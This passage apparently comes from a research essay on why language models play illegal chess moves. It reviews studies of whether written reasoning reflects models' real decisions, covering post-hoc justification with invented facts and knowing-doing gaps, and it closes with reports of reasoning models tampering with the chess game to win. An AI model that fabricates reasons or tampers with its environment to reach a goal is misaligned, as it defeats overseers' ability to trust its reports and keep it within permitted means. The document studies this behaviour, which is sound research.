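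The low agreement with the original games is more informative, because it means that ChatGPT usually suggested a different move when asked again with a different prompt. If it had an aim in those positions, the aim did not consistently lead it to one particular move.

### How well written reasons match the move

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, asked models to explain their moves in 200 endgame puzzles, then removed the moves from the explanations and had another model guess which move each explanation supported. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, a reader should often be able to work out the move from it.

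She tested GPT-4.1-mini's explanations this way on 50 puzzles. Llama 3.3-70B guessed the move correctly 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% when it also had the explanation with the moves removed, and 68% when the moves were left in. Excluding its many unreadable guesses, the rates were 9%, 17% and 78%. The explanations therefore helped Llama identify the move mostly by naming it.

In the study, the model's explanations sometimes did not fit its moves. In one puzzle, the model wrote that White should push a pawn to c7, where the king on c6 would support it, and concluded that c6c7 wins. The explanation suggests that the model aimed to promote the pawn, but c6c7 moves the king. In another puzzle, the model chose the correct move but described it as winning, although White could only draw.

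Parfenova also recorded a few people thinking aloud. They often considered a move, followed it a few steps and gave it up, whereas the models tended to present one confident plan. The comparison is small and is between speech and writing, but it is still a reason not to read a model's tidy explanation as a record of how it weighed its options.

A model's written reasons can even be made up to support an answer it has already settled on. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers and read the models' activations just before the reasoning began. For most kinds of question, a simple probe could already predict the final answer well from these activations. When the researchers altered the activations to push a model towards the wrong answer, the model sometimes justified that answer with a made-up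 fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

This complicates the evidence for board errors as well as for objectives. If a model writes that White has a knight on f3 and then proposes f3e5, it may have chosen the capture because it misplaced the knight. It may also have already settled on the capture and invented the knight to justify it. Correcting the false statement, as suggested earlier, would help to distinguish these possibilities, since the correction should change the move less often if the knight was invented as a justification.

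A model's stated reasons are more trustworthy when it needs its reasoning to reach the answer. In the study by Cox and colleagues, the probe did worst on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy factual questions, the final answer was often readable from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer appeared in the activations and the written reasoning at closer to the same time, especially in DeepSeek-R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model depends on it.

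Unfamiliar chess positions probably belong with the hard questions. GPT-5 proposed far fewer illegal moves in scattered positions when it reasoned more, so the reasoning evidently contributed to its choice of moves. The reasoning such a model writes before an illegal move is better evidence of the cause than the sentence or two ChatGPT added after its moves in 2023.

How a model is trained to reason also affects whether its reasoning matches its move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained one version of Qwen to name the best move immediately and another to write out the best line of play for several moves. They then trained both to reason about chess using reinforcement learning. After this, the version first trained on single moves chose legal moves 98% of the time, but its reasoning often had nothing to do with its answer. In one example, it discussed moving the king to f2 and activating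 the rooks, then answered b2b3. The version first trained on whole lines chose legal moves 93% of the time, and its reasoning mostly matched its moves. Another language model rated how well the reasoning matched the moves, and its ratings agreed only moderately to fairly well with those of two human experts.

### Recognising a rule and breaking it anyway

The best place to look for overriding is reasoning in which the model identifies a move as illegal and then plays it. Models often mention illegal moves while they reason. In experiments by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, only about 70% of the moves that gpt-oss-120b mentioned were legal, compared with 94% of those it finally chose. The first figure is somewhat too low because it counts some later moves in a planned line as illegal. The model evidently discarded most of the illegal moves it considered. Neither Dionisopoulos and colleagues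 nor Parfenova counted how often a model noted that a move was illegal and chose it anyway for what it would win.

Even that would not be conclusive. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 200 attempts by gpt-oss-20b to navigate a grid. In three failures that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. Walking into a wall gains nothing, so the model seems to have failed to act on what it had written rather than pursued some other aim.

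*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this a "knowing-doing gap". The models had to calculate a score for each option and choose the highest. They identified the right option in their working 89% of the time, but often failed to choose it. A chess model could likewise write that d2d4 leaves the king in check and then answer d2d4, without having decided that attacking the queen was worth breaking a rule. This may explain some of the illegal moves that models make when they have the list of legal moves.

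Showing that a model knowingly broke a rule to pursue an objective therefore requires evidence that it recognized the violation and that the objective led to it. An experimenter could ask the model to state, in the same reply, whether its king is in check, whether the tempting capture is legal, and which move it plays. If the model is overriding the rule, then among replies that answer the first two questions correctly, illegal captures should become more common as the captured piece becomes more valuable. If the model merely fails to act on its own answers, the value of the piece should make little difference. Asking the questions would probably prevent many oversights, so the experiment could show that overriding happens, but not how often it happens without them.

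### Models that tampered with the game

There is stronger evidence that an objective can lead a model to break the rules of chess in another sense, by tampering with the game. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, found that some reasoning models did this when told to win. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) attributes this to a conflict between the goal and the permitted means, because the models could no longer expect to win by playing normally.

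A rejected illegal capture changes nothing, whereas tampering with the game can bring about the result the model was told to achieve. The rival explanations are also much weaker for tampering. A model that loses track of where a knight is may propose an impossible capture, but that error gives it no reason to interfere with the game. Tampering is also not a common continuation of a game record, as a queen capture is. A model may still regard interference as a permitted way of carrying out its instructions, in which case the objective drives the behaviour but the model is not knowingly breaking a rule.

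The finding doesn't explain ordinary illegal moves, which often occur when no such conflict exists. Kuo and colleagues report that many of ChatGPT's games ended on its second or third move, after ten illegal attempts in a row. Normal play was still possible, and none of those attempts could have helped it win. The models that tampered with the game were reasoning models, but reasoning usually makes models less likely to propose illegal moves. A model that can pursue a win well enough to tamper with the game has little to gain from a move that the software will reject.
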